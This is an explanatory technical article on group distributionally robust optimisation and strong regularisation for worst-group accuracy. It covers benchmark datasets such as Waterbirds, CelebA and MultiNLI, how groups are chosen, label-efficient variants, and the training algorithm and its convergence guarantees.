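# Group distributionally robust optimisation and strong weight decay for worst-group accuracy: how to use them and how reliable they are

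## Why a model with high average accuracy can fail a group

Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) is a way to train a classifier, a program that assigns labels to inputs like photographs or sentences. Ordinary training reduces the classifier's average error. Group DRO uses training data that has been divided into groups, and concentrates on the group where the classifier currently does worst. It is meant for cases where a good average is not enough, such as a diagnostic model that works for most patients but fails for one kind. In large neural networks, its success seems to depend on regularisation, which refers to techniques that keep a model from fitting its training data too closely.

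The standard example is a bird classifier. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2019) trained a ResNet50, a common 50-layer image-recognition network, to tell waterbirds from landbirds. Its average accuracy on test photographs was 97.3%, but its accuracy on waterbirds against a land background was 60.0%, where random guessing would get 50%.

In this literature, a group is a subset of the data defined in advance, usually by the label and one other attribute. Here the label is the type of bird and the attribute is the background, which makes four groups. Slides by Sagawa and colleagues give error rates of 0.4% for landbirds on land, 5% for waterbirds on water, 21% for landbirds on water and 40% for waterbirds on land. Worst-group accuracy is the model's accuracy on the group where it does worst, in this case 60.0% on waterbirds on land.

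The average is high because landbirds on land make up 73% of the training images and waterbirds on land only 1.2%. Weighting the four groups' error rates by their shares of the training set gives an average error of 2.7%, which matches the 97.3% accuracy. In the test set, half of each kind of bird appears on the "wrong" background, so a plain average over the test images would be about 87%. Average accuracies from different papers on this dataset are therefore comparable only if they use the same weighting.

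The network's mistakes depend on the background. In the training images, background and bird type agree 95% of the time, so a rule that used only the background would label 95% of them correctly. This is a spurious correlation, a link between an input feature and the label that holds for most training examples but not in every group. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, tested whether this link causes the failure by building versions of the dataset with different degrees of agreement. A ResNet50 reached a worst-group accuracy of 91.9% with balanced backgrounds, 73.8% at 95% agreement and 38.4% at 100%. When they tested the network trained at 95% agreement on birds against a plain grey background, its worst-group accuracy rose to 93.7%. So the network had learned to recognise the birds fairly well, but the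 background was overriding what it had learned.

### Fitting every training example

Ordinary training, called empirical risk minimisation (ERM), adjusts the model's weights to minimise the average loss over the training examples. The loss on an example is higher when the model gives the correct label a lower probability. Every image counts equally in the average, and the 56 waterbirds on land make up only 1.2% of the training images.

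That explanation is incomplete, since the ResNet50 reached 100% training accuracy in every group and so classified all 56 correctly. A ResNet50 has more than 20 million adjustable weights and the training set has 4,795 images, so the network is overparameterised, meaning it has enough capacity to fit every training example. Training it until the loss is zero or nearly zero is called interpolation.

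The failure appears only on new images. The generalisation gap is the difference between test loss and training loss, and here it needs to be measured separately for each group. The gap is clearest in accuracy. Training accuracy was perfect for every group, so each group's accuracy gap equals its test error, which was 0.4 percentage points for landbirds on land and 40 for waterbirds on land. The average gap was under three points, which does not show how much the groups differ.

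A network can fit the rare images by memorising them, which would explain why it learns so little from them. *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (Holstege, Wouters and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with simulated data in which a misleading feature agrees with the label for 90% of the points. A linear classifier used that feature for most of the data and fitted the remaining tenth with random noise coordinates. The noise is different in every new sample, so what the classifier learned about the exceptions was useless at test time. A ResNet50 is far more complicated than a linear classifier, but the bird results have the same pattern.

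Two kinds of regularisation matter here, weight decay and early stopping. Weight decay, or an L2 penalty, penalises large weights by adding λ‖θ‖² to the loss, where ‖θ‖² is the sum of the squared weights and λ (lambda) sets the strength of the penalty. The usual setting for a ResNet50 is λ = 0.0001. Sagawa and colleagues used this setting in the run above and the network still fitted the training data perfectly, so "strong" weight decay in this literature means a value several orders of magnitude higher. Early stopping ends training before the model fits the training data perfectly. The ordinary bird run lasted 300 epochs, or passes through the training data, and the early-stopped run lasted one.

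### The three standard datasets

Most of the evidence on group DRO comes from the three datasets that Sagawa and colleagues used in 2019, and researchers were still testing new methods on them in 2026. In each dataset, every combination of a label and one attribute is a group. The table gives the number of training examples in each group. *ExMap* (2024), a paper on finding groups without labels, lists the counts for the two image datasets, and Holstege and colleagues list those for the text dataset.

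| Dataset | Label | Training examples by attribute | |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Landbird | Land background: 3,498 | Water background: 184 |
| | Waterbird | Land background: 56 | Water background: 1,057 |
| CelebA | Not blond | Women: 71,629 | Men: 66,874 |
| | Blond | Women: 22,880 | Men: 1,387 |
| MultiNLI | Contradiction | No negation word: 57,498 | Negation word: 11,158 |
| | Entailment | No negation word: 67,376 | Negation word: 1,521 |
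| | Neutral | No negation word: 66,630 | Negation word: 1,992 |

Waterbirds, the bird dataset in the opening example, is artificial. Sagawa and colleagues cut birds out of photographs from an existing collection, CUB, which includes an outline of each bird, and pasted them onto pictures of oceans and lakes or of forests. They labelled seabirds such as gulls and pelicans, and waterfowl such as mallards and grebes, as waterbirds, and all other birds as landbirds. In the training set, they matched bird to background 95% of the time. Because they controlled the pasting, they could balance the backgrounds in the test set, which has 642 waterbirds on land, enough to measure the group's accuracy with a standard error of about two percentage points.

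*MaskTune* (Asgari Taghanaki, Khani and colleagues, 2022) found that the dataset labels some landbird species as waterbirds and uses some background pictures that already contain other birds. With both problems corrected, ERM's worst-group accuracy was 80.8%, compared with 60% in the original paper. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (Jo, Kim and Chae, 2025) reports three mislabelled species.

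The corrections can't be credited with the whole twenty-point difference, because the ERM figure varies considerably even on uncorrected data. Jo and colleagues report 62.6%, while Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, report 69.1% after tuning. Kirichenko and colleagues obtained 73.8% on their own rebuilt version with the same 95% agreement. A method's improvement over ERM on Waterbirds therefore means little unless the same team ran both on the same version of the images.

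CelebA is a collection of celebrity photographs, and the task is to say whether the person has blond hair. The attribute is gender. In the training set, about 24% of the women and 2% of the men are blond, so a model that answered "not blond" for every man would be right about nearly all of them. Only 1,387 of the 162,770 training images show blond men. In the 2019 experiments, ERM scored 94.8% on average and 41.1% on the worst group. The test set is unbalanced here too and contains only 180 blond men. The standard error for that group is nearly four points, so small differences between methods on CelebA deserve little weight.

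MultiNLI is a dataset of sentence pairs. The model must decide whether the second sentence follows from the first (entailment), contradicts it, or does neither (neutral). The attribute is whether the second sentence contains "nobody", "no", "never" or "nothing". Crowdworkers wrote the second sentences and tended to use a negation when they needed a contradiction, so 76% of the training pairs with a negation word are contradictions. The smallest group, entailment with a negation word, has 1,521 of the 206,175 examples. Sagawa and colleagues trained BERT, a language model from 2018, on this dataset with ERM, and it reached 82.5% accuracy on average and 65.7% on the worst group.

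The three datasets share a format but not the same kind of imbalance. Yang and colleagues classified Waterbirds and CelebA as cases of spurious correlation, but MultiNLI only as a case of attribute imbalance, where one value of the attribute is much rarer than the other. Only 7% of MultiNLI's training pairs contain a negation word, so negation does little to predict the label across the whole dataset, however well it predicts the label in those pairs. A method that works on the two image datasets may therefore do nothing on MultiNLI.

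These datasets are old and the networks in the 2019 experiments are small by present standards, but larger models still have the problem. *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos, 2026) tested 194 public models that match images to text descriptions. The models had up to 3.6 billion parameters and were not trained on the test tasks. Larger models tended to do better on ImageNet, a general image-recognition benchmark (rank correlation 0.68), and somewhat less consistently on CelebA's worst group (0.48). Size made no detectable difference (0.05) on the worst group of UrbanCars, a dataset with two misleading cues in each picture. *SpurLens* (2025) also reports accuracy gaps on Waterbirds in multimodal language models, but cautions that pasted pictures may confuse such models for reasons unrelated to the background.

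### New proportions and new groups

Two different questions go under the heading of robustness, and evidence about one often gets quoted in support of the other.

Kirichenko and colleagues mention a case in which models that look for pneumonia in chest X-rays relied on the metal tokens that particular hospitals place in their scans. Suppose such a model was trained on data from hospitals A and B. We can ask how well it would do if most future patients came from B, or at hospital C, whose scans it has never seen.

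*WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020), a benchmark of ten datasets with realistic changes between training and test data, distinguishes subpopulation shift from domain generalisation. In subpopulation shift, every group in the test data also occurs in the training data, and only the proportions change. The usual aim is to do well on the worst group. In domain generalisation, the test groups are absent from training. For example, the test images in the benchmark's tumour-detection dataset come from a hospital that contributed no training images. The usual aim in such cases is a low average error on the unseen source.

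If only the proportions of the groups change, overall accuracy cannot fall below worst-group accuracy, apart from sampling error. This is because overall accuracy is an average of the group accuracies, weighted by how common each group is. The bird classifier with 60.0% accuracy on its worst group will therefore score at least 60.0% on any mixture of the four groups, within the same sampling error. The guarantee does not cover groups or data sources that are absent from the training set, such as hospital C. Group DRO cannot optimise for hospital C because it has no examples from which to compute a loss.

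In the 100% version of Waterbirds, bird and background always match in the training data, so it contains no waterbirds on land. Worst-group accuracy under ERM was 38.4% in this version, compared with 73.8% when the training data included a small number of such images.

Real cases do not always fit neatly into one category. One WILDS dataset tests models on satellite images from regions covered in training but from later years. A group can also keep its name while its contents change. Jo and colleagues left blond men with glasses out of the CelebA training data, then tested on blond men with glasses. Group DRO's worst-group accuracy was 59.8%, compared with 89.3% on the ordinary split. The four groups had the same definitions in training and testing, but the guarantee about proportions also requires each group's data to have the same distribution in both.

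Koh and colleagues use "subpopulation shift" only for known groups, whereas Yang and colleagues also use it for problems where some attributes have no training examples. A claim that a method "handles subpopulation shift" can therefore have either meaning, and readers can tell which by checking whether the test groups occur in the training data.

Sagawa and colleagues argued in 2019 that, when the groups are known, a worst-group objective does little in a network that fits its training data perfectly, because the loss is then close to zero in every group and there is no worst group to improve. Strong regularisation, through early stopping or weight decay far above the usual setting, prevents the perfect fit and makes the objective effective.

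## Choosing the groups

Group DRO needs a group label for every training example, so someone has to choose the groups before training. The usual method is to pick one attribute that might mislead the model and form a group for each combination of attribute value and task label. An attribute with |A| values and a task with |Y| labels give |A| × |Y| groups, which is four for Waterbirds and six for MultiNLI. The model does not take the group label as an input, so the trained model can make predictions without it.

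It is essential to define the groups by both the attribute and the label. Suppose the Waterbirds training images were grouped by background alone. Of the 3,554 images with a land background, 3,498 show landbirds, so a model that used only the background to classify the birds would be right on 98% of that group. It would be right on 85% of the water-background group, so its worst-group accuracy would be 85%, even though it misclassified every waterbird on land and every landbird on water.

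Some attributes are easier to label than others. Sagawa and colleagues knew the background of every Waterbirds image because they had pasted the birds onto the backgrounds themselves. CelebA already included a gender label, and for MultiNLI they only had to search for four words. Zhou, Ma and colleagues (2021) used an existing classifier to label the dialect of 100,000 tweets in *Examining and Combating Spurious Features under Distribution Shift*. Some examples have no correct label, such as the Waterbirds pictures in *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Probabilistic Group* (Ghosal and Li, 2023) whose backgrounds contain both land and water.

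Choosing the attribute also means guessing which correlation is spurious, because the training data can't show this. If every waterbird in a collection appeared on water, nobody could tell from the photographs alone whether "waterbird" referred to the bird or to the water. *Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) cites a general form of this result, in which two causal models produce identical training data but differ in which feature will remain reliable. The guess has to come from knowledge of the task. Newer methods also depend on this guess. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) proposes a technique that changes how the network represents its inputs but still starts from given pairs of label and attribute.

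The choice of groups affects the measurement as well as the training. Zhou and colleagues split MultiNLI's negation words into two sets, "nobody" and "nothing" in one and "no" and "never" in the other, which gave nine groups instead of six. Worst-group accuracy over nine groups can't be compared with worst-group accuracy over six, even on the same test sentences.

### An approximate attribute can be enough

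Sagawa and colleagues tested how closely the attribute used to form the groups has to match the intended one. They repeated their CelebA experiment with strong weight decay, but replaced gender with whether the person was wearing lipstick. They also added four attributes they regarded as distractors (eyeglasses, smiling, a double chin and an oval face). Five yes/no attributes and two hair colours make 2⁶ = 64 groups. They trained a model with group DRO on all 64, then measured its accuracy on the original four groups of hair colour and gender.

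Worst-group accuracy was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% for groups based on gender itself and 37.8% for ERM. The approximate groups kept about 84% of the improvement over ERM, probably because few men wear lipstick, so the groups of blond people without lipstick contain nearly all the blond men, mixed with some blond women. The distractors only split the groups into smaller pieces. Weighting these pieces can reproduce any weighting of the larger groups, so in principle the distractors do no harm until the pieces become too small to learn from.

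This single experiment used a close substitute for the right attribute and a dataset with 1,387 examples in its rarest group. It is not evidence of the same tolerance with a weaker substitute or a smaller dataset.

### Groups that mix opposite cases

Zhou and colleagues showed that group DRO can lose almost all of its advantage when the groups don't line up with the correlation between cue and label. They explain this with a yes/no cue S and a yes/no label Y, which are unrelated in general but tend to agree in the training data. The table gives the counts for their example, in which each group has 100 training examples, half with each value of the cue.

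| | S=0, Y=0 | S=0, Y=1 | S=1, Y=0 | S=1, Y=1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 25 | 25 | 0 | 50 |
| Group 2 | 50 | 0 | 25 | 25 |

The cue and the label agree in 75 of the 100 examples in each group, so they agree in 75% of any mixture of the two groups. Group DRO can only change the weight of a whole group, so raising the weight of the 25 examples in group 1 that contradict the shortcut also raises the weight of the 75 that support it. With correct groups, the contradicting examples would be in separate groups.

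Zhou and colleagues built conflicts of this kind into two real datasets. For CelebA they divided the training images into two groups, one with no blond men and the other with all the blond men but no blond women. For MultiNLI they made three groups, two of which mixed different negation words with different labels. Their third dataset consisted of tweets with four labels (hateful, abusive, spam and normal) and four predicted dialects. The correct partition crossed the labels with the dialects to make 16 groups, and the imperfect one used only the four dialects. In every case they measured accuracy on the correct groups and averaged five runs.

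| Dataset | ERM | Group DRO, correct groups | Group DRO, imperfect groups | Group-conditional DRO, imperfect groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 40.1% | 86.1% | 42.9% | 82.9% |
| MultiNLI | 70.8% | 77.9% | 69.7% | 75.3% |
| Tweets | 34.3% | 56.0% | 35.2% | 48.4% |

With imperfect groups, group DRO did about as well as ERM on all three datasets. The CelebA and MultiNLI partitions are deliberately adversarial, so they show that the failure is possible but don't show that it is common. The tweet result is more worrying, because grouping by dialect alone is a mistake someone could easily make. Automatic clustering did not help either. Group DRO reached 32.8% when the researchers divided the tweets into eight clusters by text similarity.

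These results are compatible with the lipstick experiment. Zhou and colleagues' criterion is whether the groups can be weighted so that every combination of attribute and label is equally common. The groups formed by crossing lipstick with hair colour come close to meeting this criterion, whereas the two mixed CelebA groups do not meet it at all.

The last column of the table shows their remedy, group-conditional DRO. It also weights the examples within each group, giving more weight to those with the highest loss, and upweights a smaller fraction of the examples in larger groups. This recovered most of the lost accuracy on CelebA and a good part of it elsewhere, although the tweet result varied widely between runs (standard deviation 6.7 points). The method can work with poor groups in training, but the researchers still used correctly labelled validation groups to choose the final model.

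### More than one misleading cue

Waterbirds has one planted shortcut, the background. Photographs from real applications often have several, and grouping by one may make the model depend more on another. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2023) names this effect after the arcade game in which hitting one mole makes another pop up.

*A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (2023) introduces a dataset called UrbanCars to measure how models handle two misleading cues at once. The task is to classify the car in each image as an urban type, such as a sedan, or a country type, such as a truck. The background is an urban or a country scene, and beside the car is an urban or country object, such as a fire hydrant or a cow. In training, the background and the object each match the car 95% of the time, independently of each other. Car type, background and object each have two possible values, which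 makes eight groups. The background and the object both fail to match the car in only 0.25% of the training images, which is 20 of the 8,000 reported in the paper's supplement.

Li and colleagues trained group DRO with labels for both cues, for the background only, and for the object only. They reported results as drops from the average accuracy on data with the same proportions as the training set. The table shows the accuracies calculated from these drops. The ERM row uses the model they selected with labels for both cues, and the other two ERM models differ from it by less than a percentage point in every column.

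| Training | Average | Only background misleading | Only object misleading | Both misleading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 97.6% | 82.3% | 86.4% | 28.4% |
| Group DRO, both labels | 91.6% | 80.7% | 88.0% | 75.2% |
| Group DRO, background labels | 96.0% | 91.8% | 69.1% | 39.5% |
| Group DRO, object labels | 95.7% | 64.3% | 95.2% | 40.8% |

With only background labels, group DRO handled misleading backgrounds but lost 17 points of accuracy when the object was misleading. With only object labels, it lost 18 points on misleading backgrounds. The test set has only 500 images, about 125 for each of the last three columns, so differences of a few points mean little, but these losses are much larger. Accuracy when both cues were misleading still rose by more than ten points in each case. Worst-group accuracy over all eight groups would therefore improve, and reporting it alone would hide the losses.

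Alavi's theory explains how both can happen at once. It describes a linear classifier and training that neutralises a cue by editing the images, so it does not apply directly to group DRO in a deep network. In this model, each cue adds a fixed amount to the score for the correct label when it agrees with that label and subtracts the same amount when it disagrees. The amount is the log-odds that the cue is right in training. If the car's shape is right 90% of the time, its amount is ln 9 ≈ 2.2. If the background and object are each right 95% of the time, the amount for each is ln 19 ≈ 2.9.

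- If only the object misleads, the score is 2.2 + 2.9 − 2.9 = 2.2. It is positive, so the classifier is right. Once training has neutralised the background, the score is 2.2 − 2.9 = −0.7, and the classifier is wrong.
- If both mislead, the score rises from 2.2 − 2.9 − 2.9 ≈ −3.7 to −0.7. The classifier is still wrong, but by less.

The background had been compensating for the misleading object. Alavi proved that in this model neutralising another cue never lowers worst-group accuracy, although it can lower accuracy on particular groups. A ResNet50 followed the same pattern on a version of Waterbirds with a watermark as a second cue. Neutralising the background lowered accuracy on images with a misleading watermark from 97.3% to 93.5% but raised worst-group accuracy from 66.5% to 93.4%.

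Labelling every suspected cue worked fairly well on UrbanCars. In Alavi's experiments, group DRO with both cues labelled had a worst-group accuracy of 80.5%, against 20.0% for ERM. But the groups shrink quickly as the number of cues grows. Alavi also trained networks to tell cats from dogs using 8,000 images with four planted cues, each right 95% of the time. All four cues are wrong with probability 0.05⁴, so the expected number of such images in the training set is 0.05. Group DRO reached only 34.4% on the worst group, and ERM scored zero. The task itself was not the obstacle, since a network trained on images in which Alavi had randomised all four cues reached 70.9%.

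Anyone choosing groups therefore has to leave out some cues, and should count the examples in each proposed group before adding an attribute. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) warns that removing known shortcuts can push a model towards unknown ones, and that a test on the known shortcuts cannot show whether the model now uses features relevant to the task.

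### Training with few group labels or none

Often the attribute is known but nobody has labelled it across the training set. Just Train Twice uses the mistakes of an ordinary model as a substitute. Liu, Chen and colleagues, in *Just Train Twice*, start from the fact that ERM does badly on the rare groups, which means that the examples it gets wrong are a rough guide to who belongs to them. The method has two stages:

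1. Train a model with ERM and collect the training examples that it misclassifies. This model must stop well before it fits the training data perfectly, since otherwise there would be no mistakes to collect.
2. Repeat the misclassified examples several times in the training set and train a new model on the result, again with ERM.

On Waterbirds, the first stage identified 87.5% of the waterbirds on land. These made up 19.1% of the misclassified examples, compared with 1.2% of the training set. On MultiNLI, it identified 67.1% of the worst group, but these made up only 2.2% of the misclassified examples, compared with 1.0% of the training set. Final accuracy was correspondingly higher on Waterbirds.

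| Dataset | ERM | Just Train Twice | Group DRO | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 72.6% | 86.0% | 91.4% | 71% |
| CelebA | 47.2% | 81.1% | 88.9% | 81% |
| MultiNLI | 67.9% | 72.3% | 77.7% | 45% |
| CivilComments | 59.4% | 69.3% | 69.9% | 94% |

CivilComments is a collection of online comments that the model must classify as toxic or not. Liu and colleagues report closing 73% of the gap between ERM and group DRO. This figure is the mean of the four shares in the last column; pooling the accuracies before taking the ratio gives 76%. Both figures average over very different results, and the share for a new dataset could fall anywhere in the range of those four.

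Just Train Twice needs no group labels for training, but Liu and colleagues used labelled validation groups to tune it, for example to decide how often to repeat the misclassified training images. In Ghosal and Li's comparison, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds fell from 86.7% to 76.0% when only 5% of the validation images (about 60) had group labels. It did not fall on CelebA, where 5% is nearly 1,000 images. Alavi reported a much lower worst-group accuracy on CelebA, 49.8%, in a comparison that used the last epoch and the same optimiser for every method. That is only five points above ERM in the same comparison, so the method seems to need careful tuning for each dataset.

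It can also cause the Whac-A-Mole effect. Li and colleagues found that after one epoch on UrbanCars, an ERM model's answers matched the background in 83% of images and the object in 61%, so most of the images it got wrong had misleading backgrounds. Repeating those images reduced the final model's dependence on the background but increased its dependence on the object. After two epochs both figures were about 71%, and stopping the first stage there made the final model rely less on the object and more on the background than ERM did. Someone who does not know about both cues cannot tell which stopping point is better.

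#### Probabilistic group labels

Ghosal and Li's method is for cases where a small part of the data has group labels. They train a separate classifier on that part to predict the attribute, then apply it to the whole training set and keep its probabilities instead of its best guess. If it gives a landbird picture a 70% probability of a water background, the picture counts as 0.7 of an example in "landbirds on water" and 0.3 of an example in "landbirds on land". The loss of group g becomes

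L_g = Σᵢ Q_ig ℓᵢ / Σᵢ Q_ig,

where ℓᵢ is the loss on example i and Q_ig is the probability that it belongs to group g. Training then minimises the largest L_g, with a correction for group size. If every probability is 0 or 1, this is ordinary group DRO.

With group labels only on the validation set, the method reached a worst-group accuracy of 91.0% on Waterbirds and 90.0% on CelebA. Group DRO with group labels for all the training data reached 90.7% and 88.7%. These differences are about the size of the variation between the three runs, so the method matched group DRO with far fewer labels. It still reached 89.2% and 89.4% when only 5% of the validation examples had group labels. Ghosal and Li use the validation group labels both to train the attribute classifier and to select the final model. Someone must also have identified the right attribute beforehand.

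#### Uncertainty inside each group

Jo and colleagues address a different weakness, that the few training examples in a rare group may not represent it well. Their method assumes that the groups are correct and that every training example has a label. They found that earlier methods could fail on rare groups when only the split between training and test data changed.

Group DRO is designed to handle any mixture of the groups as they appear in training. The hierarchical version by Jo and colleagues adds a second level, in which each group's distribution may also move away from its training examples. The limit on this movement is ε/√n_g, where n_g is the number of examples in the group and the user tunes ε. On Waterbirds, the limit for the 56 waterbirds on land is about eight times that for the 3,498 landbirds on land. Jo and colleagues measure distance between the features in the network's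 last hidden layer and do not allow an example to change its label. They chose Wasserstein distance because it allows for images unlike any in the sample, while the main alternatives can only reweight existing images.

The reported results for this method are strong under shifts within the rare groups. The method does not reduce the labelling work, and it would not correct groups based on the wrong attribute.

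### Signs of badly chosen groups

A large spread of accuracy inside one group is the most direct sign that the groups have missed something. The group's average can hide this spread, as UrbanCars shows. Suppose we take the model that group DRO trained with background labels only and test it on images with misleading backgrounds, 95% of which have the usual object. From the accuracies in the table, it would score 0.95 × 91.8 + 0.05 × 39.5, or about 89%, compared with about 80% for ERM. Someone checking only the background groups would see a clear success and miss both the subgroup at 39.5% and the 17-point loss on misleading objects.

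If group DRO fails to beat ERM on worst-group accuracy, the groups may be poorly chosen. In Zhou and colleagues' experiments with imperfect groups, average accuracy also stayed close to ERM's on CelebA (95.8% against 95.9%) and on the tweets (79.6% against 79.7%). With correct groups, group DRO lowered average accuracy on these datasets by between three and ten points but greatly improved worst-group accuracy. A network that fits its training data perfectly can also match ERM's results when the groups are good, so it makes sense to check each group's training loss before concluding that the groups are the problem.

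The training weights can help to tell the two apart. Zhou and colleagues added up the weight that group DRO gave to each combination of label and attribute in MultiNLI. When the groups were imperfect, group DRO concentrated its weight on the large group without negation words and gave less to the rare combinations that could have corrected the shortcut.

Alavi recommends reporting accuracy for every combination of the suspected cues, not just the worst. This requires extra test-set labels, covering enough examples of each combination. Li and colleagues could measure the effect with 500 test images because they had balanced the cues. A random sample of 500 with the training proportions would contain only about one image in which both cues are misleading.

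## Training on the worst group: the objective and the algorithm

Group DRO minimises the largest of the groups' average losses. If L_g(θ) is the average loss on group g of a model with parameters θ (its adjustable weights), and there are m groups, the objective is

min over θ of max{L₁(θ), …, L_m(θ)}.

### From every mixture to one group

The maximum follows from a broader aim, which is to do well whatever the proportions of the groups turn out to be. Distributionally robust optimisation in general means minimising the worst loss over a set of possible test distributions, the "uncertainty set". In group DRO this set contains every mixture of the groups. A mixture gives group g a share q_g, where no share is negative and the shares add up to 1. The model's loss on the mixture is

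q₁L₁(θ) + … + q_mL_m(θ).

Finding the highest loss over the infinitely many possible mixtures does not require searching through them, because it equals the largest group loss. The loss on a mixture cannot exceed that value, just as accuracy on a mixture cannot fall below worst-group accuracy, and a mixture that consists only of the worst group reaches it. Geometrically, the possible shares form a simplex (a triangle for three groups, a tetrahedron for four). The loss is a linear function of the shares, so it peaks at a corner, which represents a single group.

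Suppose a Waterbirds model has a loss of 0.1 on landbirds on land, 0.5 on landbirds on water, 1.2 on waterbirds on land and 0.2 on waterbirds on water. ERM weights the groups by their training proportions, which gives an average loss of 0.15. Equal proportions would give 0.5. The mixture with the highest average loss is all waterbirds on land, at 1.2, and group DRO tries to reduce this loss.

The objective ignores the other groups' losses as long as they stay below the worst group's loss. A model with a loss of 1.2 on all four groups would have the same score as the model above. *Algorithmic Bias and Data Bias* (Słowik and Bottou, 2021) gives an example with a linear classifier and two groups. Using DRO instead of ERM raised accuracy on the minority from 58% to 82% and lowered it on the majority from 97% to 83%. Whether that is a good exchange depends on the application.

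### Why earlier methods were too pessimistic

Earlier work on DRO mostly did not use groups. Its uncertainty set was a ball containing every distribution within a fixed distance of the training distribution. This distance is commonly an f-divergence, such as the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The worst case is then a reweighting of individual examples, and any example may gain weight as long as the total change stays within the limit.

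Hu, Niu and colleagues (2016) proved in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?* that this approach largely fails to achieve its purpose in classification. If the loss counts mistakes, the worst reweighting moves weight from the examples the classifier gets right to those it gets wrong. The worst-case error then depends only on how many mistakes there are, not on which examples they affect, so it ranks classifiers in the same order as their ordinary error until it reaches 100%.

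For example, suppose the worst case on Waterbirds can multiply the weight of any example by up to five. The ordinary ERM model has an average error of 2.7%, so its worst-case error is 13.5%. The group DRO model that Sagawa and colleagues trained with strong weight decay has an average error of 3.4%, so its worst-case error is 17%. By this measure the ERM model is more robust, although its worst-group accuracy is 60.0%, compared with 84.6% for the group DRO model.

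Training normally uses a smooth loss instead of a count of mistakes, but the problem remains. Hu and colleagues proved that, with an unrestricted model and full knowledge of the training distribution, the method still gives the best predictions for the training distribution. With finite data, it behaves like ERM with a steeper loss, which makes training more sensitive to outliers.

Hu and colleagues concluded that the worst case had too much freedom, and proposed that all the examples in a group should share one weight. The user chooses the groups, and only their proportions may change. They tested this with linear models on small datasets. On a letter-recognition dataset grouped by class, the error under the worst permitted change in proportions was 36.6% for ERM, 34.7% for the ball and 22.5% for the grouped version. Ordinary error rose from 14.3% with ERM to 19.3% with the grouped version.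 On a satellite-image dataset, the grouped version did no better than ERM under the worst permitted change (39.6% against 39.5%). Their version also limits how far the proportions may move, whereas group DRO as Sagawa and colleagues define it allows any mixture of the groups.

Oren, Sagawa and colleagues (2019) met the same problem with language models in *Distributionally Robust Language Modeling*. They trained models on a mixture of news and restaurant reviews and tested them on reviews alone, measuring perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. Ordinary training gave a perplexity of 32 on reviews alone and 43 on a mixture with 10% reviews. Training for the worst sufficiently large set of sentences raised perplexity above 80, because that set could consist entirely of garbled sentences that no real test would contain. Training for the worst mixture of topics instead gave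 a perplexity 5.5 points lower than ordinary training on the mixed data.

Both papers therefore support using groups to rule out implausible worst cases. The cost is that the user must know which changes are plausible.

### The algorithm, step by step

Computing every group's loss on the whole dataset before each change to the model would be far too slow. Sagawa and colleagues instead keep a running weight q_g for each group and update these weights together with the model. Each step of their algorithm works as follows:

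1. Pick a group at random, with equal probability for each, and draw a training example from it.
2. Compute the loss ℓ on the example and multiply the group's weight by exp(η_q ℓ), where η_q is a step size that the user sets.
3. Divide all the group weights by their sum, so that they add up to 1 again.
4. Change the model's parameters by a gradient step, scaled by the group's weight: θ ← θ − η_θ q_g ∇ℓ, where η_θ is the learning rate.

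The algorithm shifts the group weights towards the mixture of groups with the highest loss, while updating the parameters to reduce the loss on the current mixture. Researchers often describe this as a two-player game in which one player chooses the mixture and the other chooses the model.

In practice, each training step uses a batch of examples, so several group weights can change at once. The table shows one update with the losses from the example above, equal starting weights and a step size of 0.5.

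| Group | Old weight | Loss | exp(0.5 × loss) | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 0.25 | 0.1 | 1.05 | 0.20 |
| Landbirds on water | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1.28 | 0.24 |
| Waterbirds on land | 0.25 | 1.2 | 1.82 | 0.35 |
| Waterbirds on water | 0.25 | 0.2 | 1.11 | 0.21 |

Waterbirds on land now count for 35% of the gradient step, compared with 1.2% under ERM, which is their share of the training images. Most of the increase comes from starting with equal group weights, which already raises them to 25%.

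The updates accumulate, so a group's weight depends on the sum of its past losses. If the four losses stayed the same for ten updates, waterbirds on land would have 96% of the weight. In a real run, their loss would fall as the model learned to classify them, and another group's weight would begin to rise. A small step size makes the weights change gradually, which helps because the loss on a few examples is a noisy estimate of the group's loss.

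When a network fits its training data perfectly, the group weights hardly change. If every loss is below 0.001, every multiplier in the table is between 1 and 1.0005.

Oren and colleagues had used a more abrupt rule. They ranked the topics by average past loss and gave the worst ones as much weight as the uncertainty set allowed, so a small change in the ranking could cause a large change in the weights. They had to add several safeguards, including a minimum weight for each topic, to make training reliable. Sagawa and colleagues also found the older algorithm unstable in some settings, and regard the gradual update as their main improvement. With the gradual update, the running time for the same number of epochs differed from that of ordinary training by less than 5%, because computing the losses and gradients takes most of the time in both.

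### What the convergence proof covers

Sagawa and colleagues proved that their algorithm approaches the best possible worst-group loss under certain conditions. Let ε_T be the amount by which the worst-group loss exceeds the lowest achievable value after T steps, for a model whose parameters are the average over all the steps. The expected value of ε_T is at most

2m √(10(B_Θ² B_∇² + B_ℓ² log m) / T),

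where B_Θ, B_∇ and B_ℓ are upper limits on the size of the parameters, the gradients and the loss. Leaving out the constants, the bound is of order m√((log m)/T). Four times as many steps halve it, and doubling the number of groups slightly more than doubles it.

This worst-case bound is loose, and real training can converge much faster. If all three limits equal 1 and there are four groups, guaranteeing an error of 0.1 takes about 150,000 steps. With 64 groups, as in the lipstick experiment on CelebA, it takes about 85 million.

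The more serious restriction is that the loss must be a convex function of the parameters, so that any local minimum is also a global minimum. This holds for logistic regression but not for neural networks, so the theorem does not apply to the ResNet50 and BERT models in the same paper, and the case for using the algorithm on them is experimental. The theorem could apply to last-layer retraining, where only a linear layer changes.

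Even in the convex case, if the algorithm repeatedly draws from the same 56 photographs, the theorem covers only the loss on those photographs. It does not bound the generalisation gap, which caused the ordinary Waterbirds model to fail.

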